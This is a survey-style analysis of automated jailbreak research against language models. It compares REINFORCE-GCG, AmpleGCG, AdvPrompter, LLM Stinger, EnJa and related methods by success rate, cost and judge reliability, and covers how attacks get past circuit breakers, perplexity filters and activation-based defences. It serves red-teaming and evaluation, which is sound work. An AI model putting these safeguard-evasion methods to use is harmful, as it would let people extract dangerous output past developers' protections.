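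The published attack also cuts replies off at 128 tokens and weights the first token five times as heavily as the last. If two replies begin identically, their shared opening gets the higher of the two rewards, so a late refusal doesn't count against a promising start. Once the greedy reply is harmful, the search rejects any candidate that would make it harmless again.

In one run on Llama 3 8B, the random reply was harmful at step 7 and became the stored example. By step 17, the greedy reply was harmful too. The affirmative phrase became more likely at first and then less likely, so the search had relied on it only at the start before shifting to something else.

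### Results on HarmBench

Geisler and colleagues tested the attack on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, using 20 editable tokens, 500 steps and 512 candidates per step. For each request, they used HarmBench's classifier, built on Llama 2 13B, to judge one greedily decoded reply of up to 512 tokens.

They also put the new objective into Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), a search that treats each token as a blend of the whole vocabulary. PGD moves all the blends along the gradient at once, pulls them back towards single tokens, and then picks the token with the most weight at each position. They ran it for 5,000 steps with 25 tokens before the request and 25 after.

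| Target | GCG, affirmative | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, affirmative | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective does better in all ten comparisons and roughly doubles GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B. PGD improves less on the two Llama models, gaining only five points on Llama 2.

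The most quoted result is for circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model so that the internal activity behind harmful output becomes incoherent. The paper's abstract reports a rise in attack success rate from 2% to 50%, but the two figures come from different tests. The 2% is for plain GCG on all 200 requests. The 50% covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended Llama 3, and the attack used the harmful replies from those successes as seeds. If that subset contains all the earlier successes, it has about 146 requests, and the rate over all 200 would be at least about 37%. The rate with the ordinary affirmative seed is 23% on all 200 requests.

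A better seed also helps plain GCG. AdvPrefix is a method for choosing an opening phrase that the target is fairly likely to produce and to continue harmfully. Geisler and colleagues tried it with both objectives:

| Target and objective | Standard phrase | AdvPrefix phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, affirmative | 35% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B, REINFORCE | 73% | 81% |
| With circuit breakers, affirmative | 2% | 14% |
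| With circuit breakers, REINFORCE | 23% | 48% |

On undefended Llama 3, changing the phrase helped almost as much as changing the objective, and took about five minutes of preparation per request on two GPUs. Much of the doubling therefore came from the weakness of the standard phrase. The case for REINFORCE is stronger against circuit breakers, where it beats the affirmative objective by a wide margin with either phrase. The 48% figure is better to cite than the 50%, since it appears to cover the full set. A later attack reached 100% against the same defence, so neither figure is an upper limit.

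### Which parts do the work

Geisler and colleagues added the four kinds of reply one at a time on Llama 3 8B:

| Replies used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Seed only (plain GCG) | 35% |
| Seed and random | 36% |
| The same, with the seed extended to 128 tokens | 34% |
| The same, plus the most likely harmful reply | 56% |
| The same, plus the greedy reply | 73% |

The ablations used 50 requests, although the first and last figures match those for the full set of 200. In the middle rows, a gap of two percentage points represents a difference of one request.

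The random reply is the part that follows from the theory, but it made no visible difference. The improvement came from keeping a harmful reply that the target had already produced and from tracking the greedy reply. One random sample is a poor estimate of an average, so this isn't evidence that the theory is wrong. But in practice the attack works more by replacing a template phrase with harmful text that the target has already written than by estimating expected reward.

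Including the greedy reply in the objective may also help because the evaluation judges the greedy reply, so the objective optimises directly for the test. Geisler and colleagues write that they tried to avoid choices that help only because of greedy evaluation, but this overlap could still explain part of the 17 points that the greedy reply adds.

A second set of ablations separately varied the two places where the objective enters GCG, the gradient shortlist and the final choice among the 512 candidates. Random swaps did worse than either gradient, so the gradient carries some information in this setting. But random swaps with REINFORCE selection beat ordinary GCG by a large margin, and the affirmative gradient worked about as well as the REINFORCE gradient when both were paired with REINFORCE selection.

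This agrees quite well with the experiments by Hofer and colleagues, where random shortlists did no worse than gradient ones. Although the gradient derivation motivates the whole method, it is the easiest part to remove, so an evaluator with access to output scores but not weights could in principle run a random-swap version.

### Running time

Longer replies make each step of REINFORCE-GCG slower. On an H100 GPU with Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues measured 1.3 seconds per step for plain GCG. REINFORCE-GCG took 2.6 seconds when the replies were short refusals, about 6.4 seconds when they were long but harmless, and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. Over 500 steps, that is 11 minutes for plain GCG and between 22 minutes and almost two hours for REINFORCE-GCG.

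In the slowest case, calculating how likely each of the 512 candidates makes the long replies takes 8.9 seconds, while the judge takes 0.6 seconds. The attack shortens this calculation by scoring only the first 40 tokens until longer stretches of the reply turn harmful. PGD has no such pool of candidates across which to spread the time spent generating replies, so the new objective makes its steps take 33 times as long on average, compared with about 9 times for GCG in the same experiment.

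Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that a REINFORCE-GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes about four times as many arithmetic operations as a GCG step.

The main HarmBench results therefore compare attacks run for the same number of steps but with different amounts of compute. To check whether plain GCG would catch up, Geisler and colleagues ran it for 5,000 steps on 50 requests. On Llama 3 8B, the REINFORCE attacks were still ahead at most running times, so the extra compute alone doesn't explain the gain.

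### Is the objective consistent?

Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking with a consistent loss function, one where a better loss always corresponds to a stronger attack. The affirmative target is not consistent, as the Gemma example shows. Geisler and colleagues describe their objective as asymptotically consistent. With unlimited samples and a well-calibrated judge, a higher expected reward means a higher probability of harm.

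The judge needs to be calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the replies it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Suppose the judge scores one input's replies at 0.9 but only half of them are harmful, and scores another input's replies at 0.7 and 70% of them are harmful. The search will choose the first input, although the second is the stronger attack. This is a form of reward hacking.

HarmBench's classifier nearly always returns a score close to 0 or 1, so it would be calibrated only if it were almost always right. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random sample of successful attacks. But in one of the successes they print, the request is for help downloading torrents without getting caught, and the part of the reply shown advises the user to avoid copyrighted and illegal content.

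For GCG, the same classifier supplied the reward and determined the final success rate, so the experiment could not reveal any overfitting to it. The PGD runs are a better check because they used a smaller judge, based on Mistral 7B, for the reward. On Gemma 1.1 2B, with replies of 128 tokens, 96% of the REINFORCE attacks succeeded according to the Mistral judge and 70% according to the Llama judge. With the affirmative objective, the figures were 66% and 58%. The gap between judges was therefore 26 points when the Mistral judge supplied the reward, compared with 8 points under the affirmative objective. REINFORCE still had a higher success rate under the Llama judge, which it hadn't optimized for, so most of the improvement was probably real, but not all of it.

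Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had marked as harmful. Among successes from a single greedily decoded reply, the people agreed with StrongREJECT 59% of the time. StrongREJECT's designers had specifically tried to keep false alarms low, so it will probably be some time before a judge's scores can be read as probabilities.

Geisler and colleagues concede in an appendix that the objective would not be strictly consistent even with a perfect judge. The hand-picked replies bias it, and the baselines change whenever the replies do, so the loss at step 50 isn't comparable with the loss at step 400. The attack needs a separate score to decide which step's string to return, and that score includes a large penalty if the greedy reply is harmless. An evaluator who plots only the loss could misread the run's progress.

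### Replications

Three other sets of experiments have compared REINFORCE-GCG with plain GCG. Beyer and colleagues, who work at the same university institute as Geisler, used 100 HarmBench requests, 250 steps and StrongREJECT as the final judge. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 100 requests from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, with 300 steps and their own scorer. Xu and colleagues tested agents on three benchmarks, including InjecAgent and AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks.

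| Experiment | Target | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geisler and colleagues, HarmBench | Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |
| Beyer and colleagues, HarmBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 37% |
| | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 4% |
| Xiu and colleagues, AdvBench | Llama 3 8B | 42% | 27% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 64% |
| Xu and colleagues, AgentHarm | Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 51% |
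| Xu and colleagues, InjecAgent | Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 47% |

REINFORCE usually helps, but nobody else has reproduced the doubling on Llama 3, and in one experiment it did clearly worse on that model. The gain against circuit breakers shrank from 21 points to one, or a single request out of 100. Beyer and colleagues ran half as many steps, which may hurt REINFORCE more than GCG because the most useful part of its objective takes effect only after the search happens to produce a harmful reply. The judges also differed. Circuit breakers often make replies stutter towards the end, and StrongREJECT may be less likely than HarmBench's classifier to count such replies as successes.

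Beyer and colleagues also looked at how replies change during an attack. With plain GCG, refusals become rarer as the search goes on, but the replies that aren't refusals mostly don't become more harmful. That makes sense for an affirmative target. The pattern was nearly the same with REINFORCE, which is more surprising because REINFORCE rewards harm directly. They suspected a mismatch between the judge used in the attack and the one used in the evaluation, but using StrongREJECT for both gave similar results, and they have no explanation. Until the pattern is explained, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from optimising for harmful content and how much from suppressing refusals better.

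Sampling more replies raised the success rate more than changing the objective did in this experiment. When Beyer and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each finished GCG string on Llama 3.1 8B and counted a success if any was harmful, the rate rose from 32% to 65%. By their accounting, sampling those 50 replies took about an eighth as much compute as one REINFORCE-GCG step. This is an easier standard of success, but it suits an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can be made to give a harmful reply at all.

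### Successors

Newer attacks still adapt the target phrase to the model but drop most of the policy gradient. In Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack, Xiu and colleagues sample 30 to 100 replies at a high temperature, pick the one that scores best for harm, relevance and a few other qualities, and use its first 20 tokens as the target for a short search. Then they sample again. This is roughly REINFORCE-GCG with only the best reply kept. Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack averaged a 98.8% success rate on four models, compared with 52.5% for REINFORCE-GCG. However, they use the same kind of scorer to pick the targets, stop the attack at the first reply that passes, and measure the success rate, so the comparison favours their method.

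In *NonTextual Target Attack*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid sampling by using the judge's gradients. They alter a numerical representation of the target's current reply until the judge rates it as unsafe, then translate the change into the target's vocabulary and adjust the suffix to produce it. This requires the weights of both the judge and the target. On Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded 97% of the time according to HarmBench's classifier, 82% according to GPT-4o, 64% according to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% according to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their seven baselines don't include REINFORCE-GCG.

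OPUR, the attack Xu and colleagues built on their identity, targets agents. It runs the agent several times on the same input, finds places in the agent's own output where the name of the attacker's chosen tool would fit most easily, and inserts it there to make new target texts. The search then raises the likelihood of those texts. On Llama 3.1 8B, OPUR succeeded on 75% of AgentHarm cases, compared with 51% for REINFORCE-GCG, but on InjecAgent the lead was only 49% to 47%.

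The figures for OPUR use three runs of the agent per step. With a single run, its success rate fell to 57% on AgentHarm and 46% on InjecAgent. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it fell from 27% to 5%, slightly below REINFORCE-GCG's 7%. Most of OPUR's advantage therefore came from observing more runs of the agent before each update. REINFORCE-GCG takes one random sample per step, and Geisler and colleagues report that more samples had only a minor effect once they accounted for the extra computation. They didn't test whether this also holds for agents, whose behaviour can vary a lot from run to run.

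## Using token search to supply or improve a learned attacker

A standard GCG run tests 256,000 candidates and returns one string. Many of the discarded candidates also work, so researchers have used them to train models that write such strings directly. In these hybrid pipelines, the search and the learner share examples but not an objective. The full version has four stages: the search runs and saves its candidates, a judge removes the failures, a language model is fine-tuned on the rest, and reinforcement learning optionally improves that model. None of the published systems described here runs all four stages at full scale.

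### The candidates that GCG discards

Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, looked at why some strings with a low loss fail. The loss is summed over the whole affirmative phrase, so it can be low even if the first token is still unlikely. For a ten-token phrase, if the first token has a probability of 10% and the rest are certain, the loss is 2.3. If all ten have a probability of 75%, the loss is higher, at 2.9. But in the first case the model will usually open with some other word, probably the start of a refusal, and then continue refusing.

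They therefore saved every candidate that GCG tested and tried them all. Over 30 requests, this raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20% to 77%. Each request for which the attack succeeded had about 12,300 working strings on average.

Much of that increase comes from the number of tries. The 20% figure is for one GCG string per request, while the 77% figure counts a request as broken if any of roughly 200,000 strings works. The 12,300 working strings also represent fewer than 12,300 distinct weaknesses, since candidates from the same step are nearly identical. Liao and Sun showed the benefit of saving candidates more clearly in a smaller experiment, where they optimised one string over 25 requests and saved only the best candidate from each step. This left at most a few hundred strings, which together broke 83% of the 30 requests, compared with 23% for the final string alone.

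Saving more of the search's output helps even without a learned attacker. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) keeps GCG's optimiser and changes only how strings from several short runs are kept, selected and continued.

### Training a generator

To build the AmpleGCG generator, Liao and Sun ran GCG on 445 requests from AdvBench and used a list of refusal phrases and a classifier called Beaver-Cost to remove the strings that failed. They kept the 318 requests with working strings on both Llama 2 and Vicuna, and took up to 200 strings for each, spread over the range of losses to avoid near-copies. This gave 58,111 request-string pairs for Llama 2. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B to write the string when given the request.

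The trained generator needs no gradients and no access to the target. It reads a new request and writes as many strings as the evaluator wants to try. These are the results on 100 held-out requests, with the time needed to produce the strings for all of them:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Strings per request | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate runs, final string | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
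| GCG, separate runs, everything saved | about 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| GCG, one shared run, final string | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| GCG, one shared run, best of each step | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| AmpleGCG | 257 | 99% | 7 minutes |

The first two rows are unfairly low. Liao and Sun picked 56 of the 100 requests because separate GCG runs had failed on them, so those runs could not have scored above 44%. The generator is better compared with the fourth row, where a single six-hour run with no training came within five points of it at the same number of tries.

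The generator's lead over the saved strings is larger on unfamiliar requests and models. On 100 requests from a different test set, it succeeded 99% of the time with 200 strings, compared with 80% for the 257 saved strings. A version trained on strings from four open models succeeded on 92% of requests against a 2024 version of GPT-3.5, compared with 56% for 140 saved strings. Against GPT-4, it succeeded on only 3 of 50 requests (6%).

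Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) improved the method in *AmpleGCG-Plus* by training on every successful string and filtering with HarmBench's stricter classifier. The earlier filter, Beaver-Cost, had often counted replies as successes when they didn't refuse but contained nothing harmful. The new filter removed about 1.6 million pairs. Starting the generator from a pre-trained model also helped, even though its output is gibberish. When trained on all the data, the generator succeeded on 96% of validation requests with a pre-trained start, compared with 74% from random weights.

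When two judges had to agree, the success rate on Llama 2 within 100 tries rose from 81% to 90%. On GPT-4 it rose from 6% to 12% within 200 tries, and on GPT-4o from 16% to 18%, a difference of one request.

Against Llama 2 with circuit breakers, AmpleGCG-Plus failed on all 100 test requests. Kumar and colleagues then tried all 520 requests in AdvBench, and it succeeded on ten. Those ten must have come from the 420 requests outside the test set, most of which had supplied training data, and 22 of the 65 strings that worked were already in the training set. The results prove that the defence can be broken, but they are weak evidence that the generator can find new ways to break it.

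### Adding reinforcement learning

A generator trained only by imitation cannot adapt to a target for which nobody has collected strings. Reinforcement learning can adapt it using only the target's replies, and two projects have tried this.

*LLM STINGER* (Jha, Arora and Ganesh, 2025) skips most of the collection stage. It prompts a small Gemma model with seven published GCG strings to generate similar new ones. PPO then trains the model for 50 epochs with text-only access to the target. HarmBench's classifier rewards successful attacks. When an attack fails, a second score gives the attacker token-by-token feedback on how closely its string resembles the earlier ones.

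| Target | LLM Stinger | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 89.3% | 32.1% |
| Claude 2 | 52.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | 26.4% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.5% | 81.8% |

The most often cited results are gains of 57.2 points on Llama 2 and 50.3 on Claude 2. Both models date from 2023 and were superseded long ago, so these figures can't be used to predict how well the method would work today.

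The two methods also get different numbers of tries. Jha and colleagues saved 38 successful strings during training, and they count a test question as broken if the attacker's own string or any of the 38 works. That is at least 39 tries, while plain GCG gets one. If the tries were independent, a 5.6% chance on each would reach 89%. AmpleGCG's fourth row shows how well a collection of saved strings can work on this same model without reinforcement learning. The results table has no row for the untrained attacker or for the seven original strings, so we can't tell how much PPO added.

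Bahrami Karkevandi, Vishwamitra and Najafirad (2024), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?*, come closer to the full pipeline, though with a very small learner. They ran GCG on Vicuna-7B for 100 requests and trained a version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters on the resulting strings, updating only one small added network. They then adapted it to a new target, Mistral-7B, using soft Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that favours exploration. This stage needed only Mistral's text output.

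The reward is the BERTScore between the target's reply and a compliant opening sentence. BERTScore uses a language model's embeddings to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. This reward gives failed attempts different scores, which helps with sparse rewards, but it is a form of the affirmative target and has the same weakness.

On 400 test requests, one string that GCG had optimised on Vicuna succeeded against Mistral 87% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 91%, or 16 more requests. Success was judged using a list of refusal phrases, and the high starting rate left little room to improve. The experiment shows that a learner can start from the result of a search on another model and improve on it, but there was no run without the search to show whether it was needed.

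### Alternating between search and training

In these pipelines the search finishes before the learner starts. AdvPrompter, from Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, goes back and forth between them. For each request in a batch:

1. The learner, a base Llama-2-7B model, proposes 48 possible next tokens for each of four partial strings.
2. The target scores every proposal by how likely it makes the affirmative phrase, with the first words counting most. Text that a base model finds implausible gets a penalty.
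3. The search keeps four of the extended strings, favouring the best, and repeats until they are 30 tokens long.
4. The best finished string goes into a store of examples, and the learner fine-tunes on a sample from it.

The next batch starts with a better learner, whose proposals make the search more effective. Training uses the target's output scores but not its gradients. After training, the learner generates a string in a second or two without querying the target.

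The learner only imitates strings that the search has improved, so its training uses no policy gradient. Paulus and colleagues also tried PPO, with a reward based on the same loss. It learned to attack a single request but failed on the full training set. They blame the 32,000 choices for each token and the sparse rewards. The second reason is a bit odd, because a reward based on the loss gives different scores to different failures. Paulus's co-author Zharmagambetov also later co-wrote the RL-Hammer paper, in which GRPO trained strong attackers with a reward based only on success or failure. PPO's failure was probably due more to that particular set-up than to policy gradients in general.

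These are the success rates on held-out AdvBench requests, judged by refusal phrases and averaged over three training runs. The GCG column is for a single string optimised over all the training requests, and ten tries require running the search ten times.

| Target | AdvPrompter, one try | AdvPrompter, ten tries | GCG, one try | GCG, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33.4% | 87.5% | 36.7% | 82.7% |
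| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 96.1% | 46.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.0% | 7.7% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, warm start | 12.5% | 46.1% | – | – |

The last row is the best evidence in this literature that search can get a learner started. For the warm start, Paulus and colleagues first ran the search against the easier Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned the learner on the results, and then began normal training on Llama 2. Success within ten tries rose from 7.7% to 46.1%. On Vicuna-7B, where the learner was already often succeeding, the warm start made no real difference.

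Wen and colleagues found nearly the opposite with RL-Hammer, where training first on an easy target didn't help at all. One possible reason is that their attacker had already specialised through reinforcement learning before it was trained on the hard target, while AdvPrompter had only learned to imitate a set of search results. Nobody has compared the two kinds of initial training directly.

*Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop. The attacker, ADV-LLM, proposes tokens, the loop selects the best using the target's output scores, and the attacker is then fine-tuned on every string that has worked so far. After five rounds, a single try succeeded on 54% of requests against Llama 2 and 68% against Llama 3 8B. The Llama 3 attacker succeeded on 49% of requests against GPT-4 within 50 tries.

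Sun and colleagues did some of that work themselves, writing a starting string by hand and changing the affirmative phrase to suit each model's usual responses. On Llama 3, these two changes cut the average loss from 3.13 to 0.54 before the search began. As with AdvPrefix and REINFORCE-GCG, part of the apparent improvement in the algorithm comes from a better target phrase.

### A learned policy in place of the gradient

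A learned attacker can also help the search. Paulus and colleagues took AutoDAN, a search that uses the target's gradients to build readable strings, and replaced the gradients with a trained AdvPrompter that proposes the tokens. The success rate was as good or better, and the search ran about ten times as fast because it needed 48 candidates per step instead of 512. They conclude that token gradients are not crucial for finding attacks, which fits the random-swap results of Hofer and colleagues.

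*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to produce a shortlist of tokens for a search to choose from, like the shortlist in GCG. The attack changes up to three tokens of the request itself instead of adding a string to it. The policy is a small network on top of BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words, and it suggests 40 replacements for each position. A greedy search then tries them and keeps the ones that help most.

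During training, the policy is rewarded for lowering a safety classifier's confidence in its correct verdict on the prompt. The classifier, Llama Guard 4, is used instead of the real target to save money. The policy therefore learns to get prompts past a filter, and its success on the actual targets depends on how well this transfers. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that led to an unsafe reply. PAIR is an attack in which a prompted language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

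| Target | Judge | Untrained BERT | RL-ATTACK | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 4 | 13.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| | OpenAI Moderation | 14.7% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Llama Guard 4 | 84.5% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| | OpenAI Moderation | 38.5% | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Llama Guard 4 | 2.3% | 7.4% | 22.4% |
| | OpenAI Moderation | 15.6% | 16.0% | 3.0% |

Training helped in every row, but in most of them by only four or five points, with standard errors of three or four. An untrained model that suggests plausible words achieves most of the trained policy's score. On GPT-5.4-mini, the only recent target, the ranking of RL-ATTACK and PAIR reverses depending on the judge. Chen and colleagues don't compare their policy with shortlists chosen by gradient, although Llama 2's open weights would have allowed it. The results suggest that a learned policy can replace the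 gradient, but they don't yet show that it works better.

### Whether the search cost is paid only once

The main appeal of these generators is speed. AmpleGCG writes 200 strings for a request in four seconds, whereas GCG takes over an hour to produce one. But the four seconds exclude the search that produced the training data. At the speed Liao and Sun measured, running GCG on 445 requests takes about 540 GPU-hours. ADV-LLM needs a day and a half to two days on eight GPUs for each target, and AdvPrompter needs about 16 hours on two. Whether this upfront computation is worthwhile depends on how many test cases the generator will be used to produce.

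Each target also needs its own search. An AmpleGCG generator trained on strings found by searching against Vicuna had a 0% success rate on Llama 2, even with 100 tries. If a developer adds a defence and the evaluator keeps using the old generator, the attack is static, even though it has a large supply of strings. To adapt it, the evaluator has to run the search again or use a reinforcement-learning stage that can adjust to the defence.

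Generators don't save on target calls either. SALSA, by Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, is a very small generator that produces 100 strings in 0.04 seconds, about 85 times as fast as AmpleGCG-Plus. The target still has to answer 100 prompts, which will normally take far longer than writing the strings by either method. And it does need most of those tries:

| SALSA strings per request | Success on Llama-2-13B-Chat | Expected if every try had an independent 5% chance |
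|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The generator mostly produces weak guesses with little compute. AmpleGCG has the same problem. In a test by Sun and colleagues, it succeeded on 16% of Llama 2 requests with a single try. Needing many tries is fine for a developer testing its own model, but less so for an outsider. Chen and colleagues, for example, left GPT-5 and Claude out of the RL-ATTACK tests because they expected the providers to ban their accounts.

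### Unreadable text and narrow coverage

AmpleGCG learns from GCG's gibberish strings, so it writes gibberish too, and a perplexity filter stopped all of its plain strings, just as it stopped GCG's. Liao and Sun got the success rate back up to 80% by padding the prompt with ordinary text, which lowers its average perplexity. Padding exploits a flaw in filters that average over the whole prompt, and they admit that GCG strings could exploit it too.

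AdvPrompter avoids the problem by building readability into the search. Its strings for Vicuna-7B had an average perplexity of 12, compared with about 91,000 for GCG's. Average perplexity rose to 159 for the warm-started attacker on Llama 2, and Kumar and colleagues report that AdvPrompter's strings for that model can still look unnatural. The search seems to give up some readability to succeed against a harder target.

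Coverage is harder to fix. When Liao and Sun drew 1,000 samples from AmpleGCG with ordinary sampling, only 208 were distinct. They switched to group beam search, which penalises strings that resemble ones already chosen, and this raised the success rate as well. LLM Stinger instead rewards its attacker for producing strings that resemble seven published attacks.

*AmpleGCG* measures variety by edit distance, which counts changed characters and can't show whether different strings exploit the same weakness. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) produced 1,200 GCG strings for Gemma 2, each optimised on one request, and found that most also worked on other requests. Rajput and Subramanyam report that the paper attributes this to a shared mechanism, in which the added tokens dominate the model's processing just before it starts to reply. If so, a defence that disrupts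 this mechanism could disable most of a generator's output at once.

SALSA relies on that overlap. It never sees the request, and it learned from only 1,686 of these public strings, made on small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Rajput and Subramanyam offer a mathematical argument for why this should work. If $p_A$ is the distribution of the training strings, $p_\theta$ is that of the generator's, and $S$ is the average success rate, then

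$$|S(p_\theta) - S(p_A)| \le \mathrm{TV}(p_\theta, p_A),$$

where TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The inequality is correct, but it gives little reassurance. The training distribution covers exactly 1,686 strings, so a generator that mostly writes new strings has a distance close to 1, and the bound then allows any success rate at all. The distance is small only if the generator mostly copies.

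The experiment is more persuasive than the theory. SALSA jailbroke GPT-4o on 45% of requests within 100 tries. AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on 1% when its training strings came only from Llama 2, and on 22% when they also came from Vicuna and Guanaco. The main comparisons leave out the obvious control, which is to try 100 of the original strings on GPT-4o and measure the success rate. Still, AmpleGCG-Plus's improvement suggests that the mix of source models matters a great deal. An evaluator who wants broad coverage from a generator should probably collect its training strings from several models.

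## Chaining separate attacks and running them side by side

Two attacks can also work together without either learning from the other. In a chain, they work on the same input in turn. Usually a language model writes a fluent prompt, and token search then adds an optimised string to it. In a portfolio, the evaluator runs each attack separately against the same target and counts the strongest result. Both arrangements are easier to build than a hybrid pipeline because they leave both methods unchanged.

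### Adding an optimised string to a written prompt

A person can do the first step of a chain instead of a language model. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) wrote a prompt template by hand and then ran a search over 25 tokens at the end of it. Each iteration changes a few neighbouring tokens at random and keeps the change if it makes the target model more likely to start its reply with a chosen compliant word. The search needs the model's output scores but no gradients. With some adjustment for each target, the attack succeeded on all 50 test requests against Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-4o.

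The search helped much more on some targets than on others. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone succeeded on every request, so the search could not raise the success rate. Against Llama-2-7B, the template and search together succeeded on 50% of requests, and reached 100% only when the search began from a string that had already worked on an easier request.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *EnJa*, used a language model as the writer. Their chain has four steps:

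1. Vicuna-13B rewrites the request to disguise its purpose, and the same model checks that the result is still on topic.
2. Vicuna answers its own prompt, and the start of that answer replaces the usual affirmative target.
3. A fixed, hand-written passage called the connector tells the target to ignore its restrictions and how to begin its reply.
4. An improved version of GCG optimises 20 tokens at the end, with a penalty for replies that agree and then turn into refusals.

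They tested it on the same 50 requests. GPTFuzzer, one of the attacks in the comparison, generates variations on hand-written templates.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 86% | 88% | 64% | 38% |
| PAIR | 97% | 95% | 27% | 13% |
| GPTFuzzer | 93% | 94% | 31% | 41% |
| EnJa | 98% | 98% | 94% | 88% |

Zhang and colleagues took the PAIR and GPTFuzzer figures from another paper, so only the comparison with GCG comes from their own tests. EnJa beats GCG by 30 and 50 points on the Llama models.

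Most of that lead seems to depend on the connector, a jailbreak written by a person. Without it, the success rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 94% to 44%, below that of plain GCG, so the disguised prompt and the improved search were not enough by themselves. Zhang and colleagues also removed several other parts one at a time, but never the optimised string. The prompt and connector might have done nearly as well without that string, as the template did on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

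### GCG with PAIR and with WordGame

Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies*, combined GCG with two prompt-writing attacks, PAIR and WordGame. Vicuna-7B wrote the prompts for PAIR. WordGame hides the sensitive words of a request in a puzzle that the target has to solve. The test requests came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that most models refuse. Llama Guard and a classifier made for SORRY-Bench both scored the replies, and the classifier caught many harmful replies that Llama Guard missed.

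| Target | Judge | PAIR | PAIR + GCG | WordGame | WordGame + GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Llama Guard | 44.0% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 75.8% | 87.4% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama Guard | 9.4% | 24.0% | 37.8% | 37.4% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 31.4% | 24.2% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama Guard | 23.0% | 79.0% | 39.6% | 39.1% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 58.4% | 91.6% | 82.0% | 80.4% |

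Adding GCG to PAIR appears to help a lot, except on Llama 2, where the two judges' results conflict. But the baseline uses PAIR prompts that other researchers generated earlier, whereas the combined attack generated new prompts while querying the target. It had up to 50 tries per request and used Llama Guard to determine when to stop.

To save time, Ahmed and colleagues also limited the token search in this chain to a single token instead of the usual 20. In their published algorithm, each round computes the GCG addition before the writer has produced the prompt it will accompany. One token chosen in this way is unlikely to explain a 33-point gain on Llama 3. New PAIR prompts with the same number of tries might have done just as well, but they didn't test this or report results for GCG alone.

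The WordGame comparison is cleaner, because the search optimises its string for the finished puzzle. GCG made almost no difference, changing the results by at most 1.6 points in either direction. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the two methods interfered with each other. The target models tended to begin their responses by working through the puzzle, while GCG was optimising for responses that began with the affirmative target phrase. EnJa avoids this conflict by taking its target phrase from an actual answer to the written prompt, which is probably a better way to build a chain.

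The attacks were also tested against two defences. JBShield looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal activations, and Gradient Cuff looks for unusual behaviour in the model's tendency to refuse. On Vicuna, PAIR with GCG succeeded 37% of the time against JBShield and 58% against Gradient Cuff. WordGame with GCG succeeded 57% of the time against Gradient Cuff but never against JBShield. Neither PAIR nor WordGame had much success without GCG.

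This is the best evidence in the paper that joining the attacks helps, but it has problems. Both defences blocked every attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3, although the abstract describes the joined attacks as reliable against them. The figure for PAIR alone against JBShield is 0.04%, which is impossible on a test set of 850 requests, where a single success would be 0.12%. It may be a fraction mislabelled as a percentage, in which case the true figure is 4%.

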